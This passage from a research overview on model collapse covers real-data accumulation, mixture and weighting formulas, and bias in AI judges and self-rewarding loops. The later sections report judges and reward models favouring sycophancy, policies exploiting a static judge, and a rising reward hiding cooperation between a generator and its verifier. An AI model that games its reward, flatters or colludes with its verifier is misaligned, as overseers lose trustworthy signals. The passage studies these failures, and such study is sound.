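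- The probabilities must change smoothly as the parameters change.
- Any small change in the parameters, in any direction, must make a detectable difference to the data.

Barzilai and Shamir argue that neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. The first is plausible because language models give every token some probability, and the second is often plausible too. The third is doubtful for large networks, which usually have many parameter settings that produce identical outputs. In practice, it may be enough for the outputs to stay close to the truth even if the parameters change, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

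### How accumulation can fail

They also construct cases in which accumulation fails almost at once, although a model trained on real data alone would be excellent. In one of them, the true data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the possible models have a parameter α that ranges from 0 to 1/4. At α = 0, the model matches the truth exactly. Raising α moves a probability of α/2 from just below 1 to the range between 2 and 3, where no real data fall. Half of this probability is in a spike that can be anywhere between 2 and 3 and becomes extremely narrow and tall as α rises.

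The first model is trained on n real values. The largest is slightly below 1, so the best fit has a tiny positive α, typically around 1/(2n). With 1,000 values, this α puts about 0.025% of the probability between 2 and 3, so the model is nearly perfect.

But the first model then generates n values of its own, and there is roughly a 20% chance that at least one of them lands between 2 and 3. If one does, the second model can make it hugely probable by putting the spike on top of it and turning the dial up, which makes the spike even taller. The gain from this one value outweighs the slightly worse fit to all the others, so the second model ends up far from the truth even though its training set still contains every real value.

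The n real values can't outweigh one synthetic value because maximum likelihood doesn't limit how much a single point can count. In another of Barzilai and Shamir's constructions, the model collapses for any sample size, after a number of generations that can grow arbitrarily slowly with n. They call the examples artificial and consider accumulation unlikely to fail this way without such abrupt changes in the model. The examples refute the claim that keeping the data is always enough to prevent collapse, but they aren't evidence that language models will behave like this.

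A more ordinary failure involves cases missing from the original data. Amin and colleagues describe a classifier that learns from n correctly labelled examples. One type of input appears on average once in n draws, so, like "windowsill" in the earlier example, it has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the original data. If it is missing, the model has to guess its label and may get it wrong. In later generations, developers add new examples, some labelled correctly and some labelled by the current model, and train on all the data so far.

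Every time the model mislabels the rare input, it adds another wrong label to the training data. It corrects the mistake only if the number of correct labels catches up with the number of wrong ones. If three-quarters of new labels come from the model, there is a 50% chance that this never happens, and with no new correct labels the mistake is permanent. Retained data can preserve only what it originally contained. Amin and colleagues also show that other learning methods can avoid getting stuck with such mistakes as long as some new labels are correct, for example by checking where the new labels contradict the previous model.

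### Training on part of the pool

Accumulation also assumes that each model trains on more data than the one before. Kazdan and colleagues concede that this "might also be unrealistic", because training would require more compute with every generation. They therefore tested a version that keeps all the real and synthetic data in a pool but trains each model on a random subset of constant size.

They compared this with replacement and full accumulation in five settings: Gaussians, kernel density estimation, linear regression, language models trained on TinyStories, and fine-tuning on HelpSteer2. The error was always higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. The published abstract is more cautious, describing "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation".

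Dey and Donoho simulated a million runs of the same scheme over 100 generations, estimating the centre of a Gaussian, and couldn't tell whether the error converges or keeps rising very slowly. It converges when the estimate is a simple average of large samples. The new batch at generation t still shifts the pool's average with weight 1/t. Drawing the subset and generating the new batch both add noise, but the squared weights still have a finite sum, so the error levels off at π²/2 − 2, or about 2.9, times the first model's error, compared with 1.64 times when each model uses the whole pool.

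The error stays limited even though later models train on very little real data. If each model trains on 1,000 examples, the thousandth model gets one real example on average. The rest come from earlier models, most of which barely differ from one another because the pool of data had almost stopped changing by the time they were trained. The original data therefore still influences new models through the earlier ones it shaped, as long as developers draw from the whole history and don't favour recent output.

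### Whether developers really accumulate data

Keeping the original data is still standard advice in 2026. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists accumulation as a way to mitigate collapse. Researchers disagree more about whether data accumulates without deliberate effort.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that, in practice, developers add new training data to the old data instead of replacing it. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so training sets have grown. Kazdan and colleagues also say that old web text stays available, and they quote an investor as saying that AI-generated data won't replace the Mona Lisa or *The Lord of the Rings*. They think the most realistic scenario is that many models add synthetic data while people continue to add real data. They call their own experiments pessimistic because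 they use synthetic data indiscriminately, whereas developers filter heavily for quality.

The token counts show that datasets grew, but not that each new dataset contained the old one, or how much of the growth was synthetic. Text that remains on the web also helps a model only if developers select it for training. A filter that selects for polished writing could discard a larger fraction of the human text than of the model output, which would lower the share of human text in the training data even if no text had been deleted from the web.

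Accumulation describes web text reasonably well, and the fixed-budget version is more realistic. It describes later training stages poorly, because no archive keeps the earlier examples unless someone chooses to reuse them. Reusing them is easy, since a fine-tuning set like HelpSteer2 has only about 12,500 examples and takes almost no storage.

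## How much real data keeps training stable

Accumulating data across generations limits the error even when the real share of the training set shrinks toward zero. Other results seem to contradict this. Some researchers find that retraining is safe if only a small part of the mixture is synthetic. Others find that even a little synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Another group reports that one real example per generation can prevent collapse.

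Most of the disagreement comes from conflating three things: the fraction of the training set that is real (the real share, α), the number of real examples (the count), and whether those examples are retained from earlier rounds or freshly collected. A set of 1,000 examples with 100 real ones has the same real share as a set of 100,000 with 10,000 real ones, but a hundredth as many real examples. In both cases, developers could reuse the same real examples in every generation or collect new ones each time.

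### Estimating a mean from a mixture

We can calculate how much each quantity matters when the real data follow a normal distribution with known variance σ² and unknown mean. Each generation trains on n values, of which αn are real and the other (1−α)n come from the previous model. The new model's mean is the average of all n values.

Suppose the real values are fresh every time. The synthetic values centre on the previous model's estimate, so the new estimate inherits a fraction 1−α of the previous error. Averaging n random values also adds an independent error with variance σ²/n. In the long run, the expected squared error V stops changing, so it must satisfy:

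V = (1−α)²V + σ²/n

V = (σ²/n) / (α(2−α))

With a real share of 10%, the error settles at 5.3 times σ²/n, the error of a model trained on n real values.

If developers instead reuse the same αn real values in every generation, the average of those values misses the true mean by a fixed amount, with variance σ²/(αn). No new information arrives to correct it, so the estimates end up wandering around the wrong value. The total is:

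V = (σ²/n) × (1/α + (1−α)/(α(2−α)))

With a real share of 10%, this is 14.7 times σ²/n. The fixed miss contributes 10 and the wandering 4.7.

These formulas are illustrative and don't describe any particular experiment. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) proves a more general result that includes the formula for fresh data. The same kind of calculation gives the formula for reused data.

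The table compares two ways of lowering the real share. In the "same total" columns, n stays fixed, so a lower share means fewer real values. The errors in these columns are multiples of σ²/n. In the "same count" columns, the number of real values per generation, r, stays fixed, so a lower share means more synthetic values. The errors in these columns are multiples of σ²/r, the error of a model trained on r real values alone.

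| Real share | Same total, fresh | Same total, reused | Same count, fresh | Same count, reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.01 | 1.21 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 10% | 5.26 | 14.74 | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| 1% | 50.25 | 149.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

When the total amount of data is fixed, cutting the real share from 50% to 1% multiplies the error by 38 for fresh data and by 56 for reused data. When the number of real values is fixed instead, the same cut slightly lowers the error for fresh data and raises it by an eighth for reused data. So in this example, nearly all the increase in error in the "same total" columns comes from having fewer real values, rather than from their smaller share.

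The errors for fresh data in the "same count" column are below 1 because each model passes on some information from earlier real batches that the developers no longer have. The errors for reused data are above 1, so a developer would do better to train on the real values alone. This was also true of accumulation, where the factor was 1.64.

Collecting fresh data and keeping it works better still. At a real share of 10%, two pooled batches of real values, with no synthetic data, have an error of 5.0σ²/n. That is already lower than the 5.3σ²/n that the mixture approaches after many generations, and after 20 generations the pooled error is 0.5σ²/n. This comparison assumes the source doesn't change and developers are allowed to keep the data. He and colleagues study the case without retention partly because privacy laws such as California's can limit how long a company keeps personal information.

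Short experiments can also make a low share of real data look safer than it is. If the first model trains on n real values and each later model trains on a mixture with 1% fresh real data, the error is about 10σ²/n after ten synthetic generations but eventually reaches 50σ²/n.

### When synthetic data is biased

So far, the model's samples have centred exactly on its own estimate. But some sampling methods, such as beam search, add a systematic error. Suppose every batch of synthetic values is shifted by an amount b. The new estimate then inherits a fraction 1−α of the old bias plus the new shift, and the bias B settles where:

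B = (1−α)(B + b)

B = b(1−α)/α

The share of real data controls how far a repeated bias can build up. The long-run bias is b when 50% of the data is real, 9b at 10%, and 99b at 1%. Dataset size doesn't appear in the formula, so ten times as much real data doesn't reduce this bias if the synthetic data also grows tenfold. Fresh data doesn't reduce it either, because the calculation is the same for reused data. The number of real examples does control random error.

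This helps explain the result in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), where Dohmatob and colleagues show that a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving with scale. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes this result as degradation that persists even when a constant fraction of the data is real. Unlike in the mean-estimation example, the real and synthetic shares stay fixed as the total grows, and adding more synthetic data does not remove its flaws.

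The effect can appear after a single round of training. Suppose 1% of the values are synthetic and their mean is off by one standard deviation. The mixture then has a bias of 0.01σ and a squared bias of 0.0001σ², which equals the variance of a mean estimated from 10,000 real values. With a million values, the total squared error is about 100 times what it would be with real data alone. The error is still tiny, so this is collapse only in the sense that more data helps less than it should.

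Bertrand and colleagues study whether small errors grow or disappear when developers repeatedly retrain on one fixed real dataset plus the latest model's output. According to He and colleagues, this work shows that the procedure avoids collapse if the proportion of synthetic data is small. The mean-estimation example needs no such limit, because any real share above zero shrinks inherited errors. But a complicated model might magnify the errors in its training data. If each retraining multiplied them by 1.25, the next model would inherit 1.25(1−α) times the old error, where α is the real share. The error would then shrink only if the real share were above 20%. Below that, it would grow however large the dataset was.

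A developer can't easily measure that multiplier for a large language model, so this doesn't yield a recommended percentage. The condition described by He and colleagues also guarantees stability for mixtures with little synthetic data, but it doesn't imply that mixtures with more will collapse.

### One real example per generation

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, are much more optimistic about how little real data is enough. They study exponential families, standard statistical models that include the bell curve and the coin toss. In each generation, the model trains on M of its own samples and m examples from an outside source. They prove that when m = 0, ordinary maximum likelihood training ends with the model producing only a few of the outputs it could originally produce.

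Even one outside example per generation can prevent this. The parameters then keep moving, but they settle into a stable pattern in which the probability of any setting is proportional to:

exp(−2m × D)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly the model matches the outside source. Settings far from the source have a high D and are therefore rare.

The result no longer depends on M, the number of synthetic samples. For a bell curve with unknown mean, the estimated mean has a variance of σ²/(2m), which matches the 0.50 at the bottom of the "same count, fresh" column. With one real example per generation, the estimate is therefore typically off by about 0.7 standard deviations, whether the model generates a thousand samples each time or a billion. One real example can stop the model from losing its variety, but the model will still match the source poorly.

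Jangjoo and colleagues examine whether variety survives, while *Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob and colleagues, examines whether accuracy keeps improving. Their results don't conflict, because a model can keep its variety even if its accuracy stops improving.

Jangjoo and colleagues checked their theory on a model of ten two-valued variables, similar to ten coins with the same bias. Each generation trained on 50 of the model's own samples plus one outside example, and the model hadn't collapsed after ten million generations. They also tried replacing outside data with a prior, an assumption about plausible parameter values used in training. This sometimes worked, but a prior can only preserve what someone assumed in advance. With one common type of prior, a model of Poisson-distributed counts still collapsed to producing only zeros, while a small amount of outside data prevented this.

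He and colleagues found a similarly low threshold when estimating the variance of a bell curve. The expected error stays finite if the real data's total weight is above a minimum, which for large samples is about the weight of one synthetic value. With 100 synthetic values per generation, the minimum is about 1%. But neither result covers large neural networks. Jangjoo and colleagues point out that these networks have far more parameters relative to their data than the theory assumes.

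### Giving real examples more weight

In an ordinary mixture, every example counts equally. He and colleagues asked what happens if developers give the fresh real data a total weight w and the synthetic data 1−w, whatever the numbers of examples. If there are k real examples for each synthetic one, the best constant weight is:

w = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, k is 1 and the best weight is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. When 10% of the data is real, k is 1/9 and the best weight is 0.28, so each real example should count about 3.5 times as much as each synthetic one.

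Weighting helps most when real data is scarce. In the mean-estimation example, it lowers the long-run error from 5.3σ²/n to 2.8σ²/n when 10% of the data is real, but only from 1.33σ²/n to 1.24σ²/n when 50% is real. In simulations with 100 real and 100 synthetic examples per generation, He and colleagues found the lowest error at a weight of about 0.62, as the formula predicts. Their theorem also covers logistic regression, and therefore the simplest kind of reward model.

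The formula for w assumes that synthetic data is unbiased. Weighting also reduces bias, because w replaces α in the bias formula. When real data makes up 10% of the mix, raising its weight to 0.28 reduces the long-run bias from 9b to 2.5b. But if developers know that the synthetic data is biased, they should give real data more weight than the formula recommends.

With a constant weight, the error never reaches zero, because old real data gradually loses its influence. He et al. show that developers can do better if they know how many generations there will be and choose the weight accordingly. With enough synthetic data, the error then falls almost as fast as if they had kept all the real data, because each model works rather like a running average of everything collected so far. Keeping the real data is simpler when possible. At a 10% share of real data, four retained real batches used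 alone give an error of 2.5σ²/n, which is lower than the best constant weight achieves.

All of this depends on knowing which examples are real. To tell real examples from synthetic ones, He and colleagues suggest watermarks and statistical detectors. Developers who collect human data themselves can record where each example came from, which is easier and more reliable than working it out later.

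### Diffusion models at three real shares

In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) tested how fresh data affects diffusion models trained on generated data. Their main dataset had five clusters of points in ten dimensions. In each of 20 generations, they trained on a mixture of fresh points and the latest model's output, without marking which points were fresh.

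With 10% real data, the generated points spread out further with each generation. With 50%, they spread somewhat but kept their overall structure, and with 90% they stayed stable throughout. The spreading at 10% differs from the shrinking bell curve under replacement, so checking only for lost variety could miss it.

The theory gives a reason for the pattern. Under its assumptions, the effect of an error made m generations ago is multiplied by (1−α)^(2m), as in the mean-estimation example. When the real share α is 10%, an error from ten generations ago still has 12% of its original effect. When the share is 50%, about a millionth of the effect remains after the same ten generations. When it is 90%, only 1% remains after one generation.

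Each new model also adds errors of its own. The discounting result requires these new errors to be small and to shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. Khelifa and colleagues prove that if every generation adds an error above some minimum size, the models never converge to the true distribution, even with a high share of real data. They also warn that the data needed to keep errors small may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

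Similar behaviour appeared in an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The "fresh" pictures were new draws from the same fixed collection. The experiment therefore measured how far the models drifted from the collection, but couldn't show whether new photographs would have corrected gaps in it.

### Count against share in fine-tuning

Kazdan and colleagues used a language model to compare the effects of the number of real examples and their share of the training data. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on HelpSteer2, the dataset from their earlier experiment, had it write 100,000 responses, and kept the 55,000 that were no longer than 512 tokens. They then mixed 128 to 12,000 real examples with varying numbers of synthetic ones, fine-tuned a model on each mixture, and measured its loss on real text it hadn't seen.

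The number of real examples alone explained 59% of the variation in loss, and the share of real data alone explained 34%. These figures use one over the square root of the count and the logarithm of the share, which fitted the results better than the raw numbers. Each quantity improved the fit when added to the other, with p-values below 10⁻²⁴, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. However, the percentages depend on which mixtures the researchers chose. A narrower range of counts would probably have made the count seem less important.

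Synthetic data helped only when there were about 1,024 real examples or fewer. In those cases, the best number of synthetic examples to add was also close to 1,024. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always made the model worse, and removing all of it sometimes helped more than doubling the real data. The exact turning point is uncertain because the next number of real examples tested was 4,096.

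One would expect this pattern from data that is plentiful but slightly biased. When the real dataset is small, random error is large, and extra examples reduce it even if they are imperfect. Once there is enough real data, random error is small, and the bias in the extra examples outweighs their benefit.

The benefit for small datasets may also be exaggerated. The model that wrote the synthetic responses had apparently trained on all of HelpSteer2, about 12,500 examples, so a mixture with 128 real examples contained indirect information from thousands of others. A developer who had only 128 real examples couldn't have produced the same synthetic data. The experiment also covered only one round, so it doesn't test whether errors build up across rounds.

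*How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2025) reports that performance also fell as the synthetic share rose in pretraining, the first pass over a very large body of text. If the total amount of text stays the same, though, a higher synthetic share means less human text, and either change could explain the drop. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the amount of human text independently of the share.

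### Real data in the starting weights

A model can still depend on real data even when its training set contains none. Developers usually start from a model already trained on a large amount of human text, so its weights (learned parameters) retain some of that information. The effect of further training depends on whether each generation starts again from that original model or continues from the previous one.

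Gu and colleagues compared these options using OPT-125m, the small model from the WikiText-2 experiment. They took about 1,000 short passages from software documentation. In each of 50 generations, they had the latest model continue every passage and trained only on the continuations, so the training data contained no real text even though the prompts were always real.

To measure variety, they gave every model the same questions and converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Their main measure is the logarithm of how widely these lists spread across all 384 dimensions, so it falls when answers become more alike.

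| Starting point for each generation | Change after 50 generations | Typical variance left per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −151 | 67% |
| Previous model | −1,537 | 2% |

Neither series of models was trained on real text, but starting each model from the original preserved far more variety than starting it from the previous model's weights. Repeated phrases also increased more when each model started from the previous one.

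A second measure gave the opposite ranking, falling by 142 with restarts and by only 2 with inherited weights. It is an upper limit that includes a generous allowance for answers it leaves out, and Gu and colleagues argue that this allowance hides the loss of variety. Their explanation is plausible, especially given the repeated phrases, but the size of the gap clearly depends on the measure.

Developers should therefore keep an early model as well as the early data. Restarting from that model limits how much damage can pass through the weights. But it can't add anything the original model never learned, and the synthetic data still carries errors from one generation to the next.

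### Enough real examples of each rare case

A large dataset may still include very few examples of a rare case. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the real data and each generation receives 40 fresh real examples. On average, two come from the rare group, and there is a 13% chance that none do. With 400 fresh examples and the same proportion of real data in training, the average is 20 and the chance of none is about one in a billion.

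In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) used 128 training examples per generation. They defined the core of each rare group as its most typical members, and counted a series of retrained models as a failure if the sixth model gave that core less than half its true probability.

In one experiment with a two-dimensional diffusion model, 40 of the 128 examples (31%) were fresh real data. The rare group made up 5% of the real data, and the researchers added random noise to every synthetic example before reusing it. About 26% of the series failed. Adding noise to only a quarter of the synthetic examples, but with twice the standard deviation to keep the average variance the same, raised the failure rate to 52%. The share, count and freshness of the real data did not change, so a rare group's survival also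 depends on what happens to the synthetic data between generations.

Counting pictures by category can miss the loss. In an experiment with Fashion-MNIST, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags after six rounds, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. Noise had moved pictures of other items into the "bag" category and typical bags away from its centre.

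Running hundreds of full series for every possible mixture would take tens of thousands of training runs, so Zhang and colleagues developed a way to forecast the risk. They train models for a single generation on datasets with different numbers of rare examples and record how often each model produces the rare group. They use those results to calculate how likely each possible number of rare examples is in the next training set, and repeat the calculation for six rounds.

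For the two-dimensional diffusion model, the forecasts missed the observed failure rate by an average of 2.6 percentage points across 42 settings. Forecasts that ignored how the noise changed the models' behaviour missed by 13 points. For eight of nine other generators, the average error stayed below 6 points. The ninth, standard DDIM, which is a different method of sampling from a diffusion model, had an error of 16 points. Its behaviour kept changing from one generation to the next, which single-generation tests can't detect. Following that model for six rounds revealed the problem, so a developer using these forecasts should still run a few complete series as a check.

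## Why preference labels differ from generated text

Keeping the original data limits a generator's error, so one might expect it to do the same for reward models. Developers would keep the original human comparisons and add AI labels to them, and the reward model would stay close to human judgment. The regression proof even seems to suit reward models better than generators, because each model in it passes labels to the next one. But the argument relies on four premises:

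- Label errors average to zero.
- The human judgment that the labels should represent stays fixed.
- The responses under comparison keep coming from the same source.
- Nothing selects which data survive into the next round.

These are reasonable for text sampled at random from a well-fitted generator. Preference labels can violate all four.

### Adding a constant bias to the regression

Under accumulation, the error from generation i has a weight of 1/i, which is enough to keep random errors bounded. Suppose instead that every model's labels lean the same way, so that each synthetic batch is off by b, on average, from the model that produced it. The weights stay the same, but errors in one direction add up in full:

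drift under accumulation = b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The sum starts at 1/2 because people labelled the first batch. It grows very slowly but without bound. Under replacement, every generation after the first adds all of b.

The table compares these with three other arrangements. The figures come from calculation, not from experiments on real reward models.

| Arrangement | 10th model | 100th model | Limit |
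|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 9b | 99b | none |
| Accumulation | 1.9b | 4.2b | none |
| 10% human labels, the rest from the latest model | 5.5b | 9.0b | 9b |
| Accumulation, with 10% human labels in each new batch | 1.6b | 3.1b | 9b |
| Accumulation, with a fixed judge | 0.9b | 0.99b | b |

With a human share α of 10%, the formula b(1−α)/α from the mean-estimation example gives the limit of 9b. Plain accumulation would need about 12,000 generations to drift that far. Over any realistic number of rounds, plain accumulation therefore does better than a fixed 10% human share that discards the old AI labels, even though only the fixed share has a guaranteed limit. Keeping all labels and adding human labels to each batch does better than either.

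For a reward model, suppose b is half a point of extra reward for the longer of two equally good responses. After ten generations of accumulation, the bonus is almost a full point, and by the Bradley–Terry formula the longer response wins 72% of the time instead of the correct 50%. After 100 generations, it wins 89% of the time.

The last row describes a judge that developers never retrain on labels from the loop. Its labels differ from human judgment by b, whatever the previous model estimated, so the bias is added only once. This is a good reason to keep a judge fixed, but the reward model still ends up with nearly all of the judge's bias, however many AI labels developers collect.

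### Measured bias in judges and reward models

This would be harmless if b were close to zero. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured b for five habits of language models: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each habit, they had GPT-4o write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, differing mainly in that habit. Three people compared each pair, and the researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

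The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. People picked the sycophantic version about half the time, while the AI judges picked it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. If the judges' choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, their rates would correspond to a bonus of 1.1 to 1.7 points for sycophancy.

That conversion is rough. The models would also probably disagree with people less often on ordinary pairs, because the researchers built these pairs to expose the habits. The direction of the errors is more informative. People slightly disliked the habits, while a strong reward model favored them. On average, having more of a habit correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward model's choices.

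Some of this bias seems to arise in training. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind the four reward models. When only one response contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Although this pattern is very weak, the trained models favoured jargon so much more than people did that they disagreed with the human majority on over half of the jargon pairs. If each reward model labels the data for the next one, this kind of exaggeration can recur in every generation. The constant b represents this effect.

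Telling the judge what to avoid doesn't reliably help. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) examined labels from Google's Gemma, which chose between responses according to the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. The paper reports that a reward model fitted to these labels still rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution explicitly discourages it.

Using several judges may not help much either. *CARE* (2026) points out that judges can share a bias toward long or formal answers, so their errors are correlated and averaging doesn't remove the shared part. Additional training can reduce a known bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which the biased response was always the rejected one, and average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. For sycophancy, however, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models were initially slightly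 less sycophantic than people and the training overcorrected.

### How average agreement hides bias

Developers often justify an AI judge by showing that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) found average agreement of 67.5% between two people and 66.5% between people and GPT-3.5. By this measure, GPT-3.5 looks like an adequate replacement for a second person.

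But a judge's rate of agreement with human labels doesn't show whether its errors favour one kind of response. Two judges could each match the human label on 700 of 1,000 pairs, with one making its 300 errors at random and the other making all 300 in favour of the more flattering response. With enough labels, the first judge's errors average out, but the second judge's labels train the reward model to reward flattery.

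*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a judge for short stories built from several models. The researchers chose the combination that best matched earlier human ratings, with a correlation of 0.644. They then tested it on 60 pairs of stories, each with one story from a reasoning model and one from a model without reasoning training. Seven readers gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes, while the judge picked the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs.

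These two percentages aren't directly comparable. If 55% of readers preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that perfectly predicted the majority would choose it 100% of the time. The results for DeepSeek's models are therefore better evidence of bias. Readers gave the reasoning model, R1, only 42.9% of the votes against its counterpart V3, but the judge chose R1 in 95% of those pairs. With only 20 pairs, the readers' lean towards V3 could be due to chance, but their votes don't support a near-unanimous preference for R1.

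A smaller test in *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, the notation that produces headings and bullet points. Two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time and barely agreed with each other. Four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. The test used only 30 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose markdown about as often as the people did, so developers can't assume that all judges share a given bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends measuring each judge's biases as well as its overall accuracy.

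### When people choose which data survive

The premises that the target and the source of responses are fixed are also doubtful, since a policy's responses change as it trains and people's tastes can change as they use it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model trains only on the outputs users pick, and their preferences adapt to the model, whichever output starts with an advantage can eventually dominate. With enough reference data in each round, the system instead has a single stable outcome.

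Repeatedly training a model on the outputs users choose can narrow what it produces, even if users' tastes never change. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and users choose one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, consists of pictures chosen this way. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) showed in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that if developers repeatedly train on such choices and use no other data, the average reward keeps rising until the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward.

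Suppose a model draws red and blue butterflies equally often. Users see two pictures at a time, and when the colours differ, they pick blue 55% of the time. Blue butterflies then make up 52.5% of the chosen pictures, so the next model, trained on those pictures, draws blue 52.5% of the time. Blue passes 90% after 22 rounds and 99% after 45. Humans made every choice, but the loop turned their mild preference for blue into almost entirely blue output.

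The original pictures can limit this shift. If they make up 10% of every training set, the share of blue settles at 69%, and if they make up half, it settles at 52%. If generated pictures accumulate in the training set and no new originals are added, the share of blue is about 60% in the hundredth model and still rising, because selection pushes in the same direction every time, as a constant bias does.

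Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the original data if the share of real data exceeds 50% when users choose between two pictures, or 75% when they choose among four. Training doesn't necessarily fail below these thresholds, as the butterfly example shows. They also show that when users choose among very many pictures, t rounds of selection have the same effect as standard reward training with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the original model, so each extra round weakens the penalty.

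A selection rule can also change things it doesn't measure. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the researchers favoured generated pictures that a classifier labelled with high confidence. The rule ignored the category, but the classifier was more confident about some categories than others, so the mix of categories grew increasingly uneven. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the mix stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Real data was less effective against deliberate manipulation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of it failed to protect the model from attackers who tampered with the choices.

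More human selection can make a model worse by its own users' standards. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) trained two image models that also learned from each other's output. One had a reward for warm colours and the other for cool colours. At first, each model's training data was half real and half curated synthetic. They then added 2,000 curated pictures to the 8,000 the warm model trained on each round, which raised its curated share to 60%.

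The extra curation made the warm model's pictures warmer when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. Above that share, it made them less warm, because the added pictures carried more of the opposite preference. The change also cut the share of real data from 50% to 40%, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of curation. But the reward still rose after the same cut when the two models shared less data. A similar problem can affect open reward models, because their developers often combine responses and labels from several companies' models.

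Selection can also apply to variables. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) study a common first step in statistics, in which researchers with thousands of possible predictors keep only those most closely related to the label. One of their datasets has 71 observations and 4,088 measurements of gene activity. When a model trained on earlier labels supplies the new ones, the ranking of the predictors gradually changes, and useful predictors drop out. Retraining the final model on real labels can't bring them back, because they are not among its inputs.

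In the simplest version of the theory, the ranking of predictors becomes no better than chance, so a developer who keeps 100 of 4,000 has a 2.5% chance of keeping any given useful one. A fixed share of real labels prevents a complete loss of information, but if 10% of the labels are real, the gap between useful and useless predictors eventually shrinks to 10% of its original size. Detecting a gap that small takes roughly 100 times as many labels. Accumulating labels can solve this problem because the dataset keeps growing, but only if the useful predictors still rank higher in the pooled data; if the order has reversed, more data reinforces the wrong order.

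Zhang and Chen don't study reward models, but a developer could run into the same problem by using AI labels to choose the criteria for a grading rubric and collecting human labels only afterwards.

### Models that reward themselves

A self-rewarding model is the purest example of a label loop, because the same model writes and judges the responses. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to get around two limits of ordinary reward models: human labels may cap their quality, and the reward models don't improve while the policy trains. In each round, the model answers new prompts, scores its own answers and trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. After three rounds, a version of Llama 2 70B trained this way beat Claude 2 and an early GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, and had also become a better judge. But the leaderboard relies on an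 AI judge, so part of the leaderboard gain could come from a style that AI judges score highly.

Later work found that the gains tend to run out. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that if the judge doesn't improve along with the policy, its feedback stops being useful and the policy learns to exploit it. Meta-Rewarding, a follow-up method, also has the model grade its own judgments, which trains the judge but adds no outside information.

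The failure is easy to measure in mathematics, because researchers can check the answers afterwards. One popular method samples several answers to each problem and rewards the most common one. If a model gives the same answer 60% of the time, this pushes it towards always giving that answer, whether it is right or wrong. The average score can rise quickly at first, since the most common answer is often right for many problems, but the method cannot correct the others.

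Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that rewarding consistency soon gave results close to training on the correct answers, but could also come to favour confidently wrong answers. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, traced the problem to a bias like the one in the regression calculation. Models over-rewarded mistakes they were confident about, training made them more confident, and the errors compounded.

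The outcome depends heavily on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), rewarding the most common answer produced lasting gains only for models already specialised in mathematics. A general 3-billion-parameter model improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 training steps, by which point it was giving the same output whether or not it was right. Rewarding a model's own certainty led to collapse in every setting. The reward usually keeps rising during these collapses, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that a rising reward can hide cooperation between a generator and its verifier. Developers therefore need some evidence from outside the training loop.

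Retraining a judge inside the loop doesn't always make it worse. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes tasks, another solves them and a judge adapts to the solver. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a fixed test for reward models, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, with a 3.7-point gain on chat. This result covers only a small number of rounds and the kinds of errors that RM-Bench tests.

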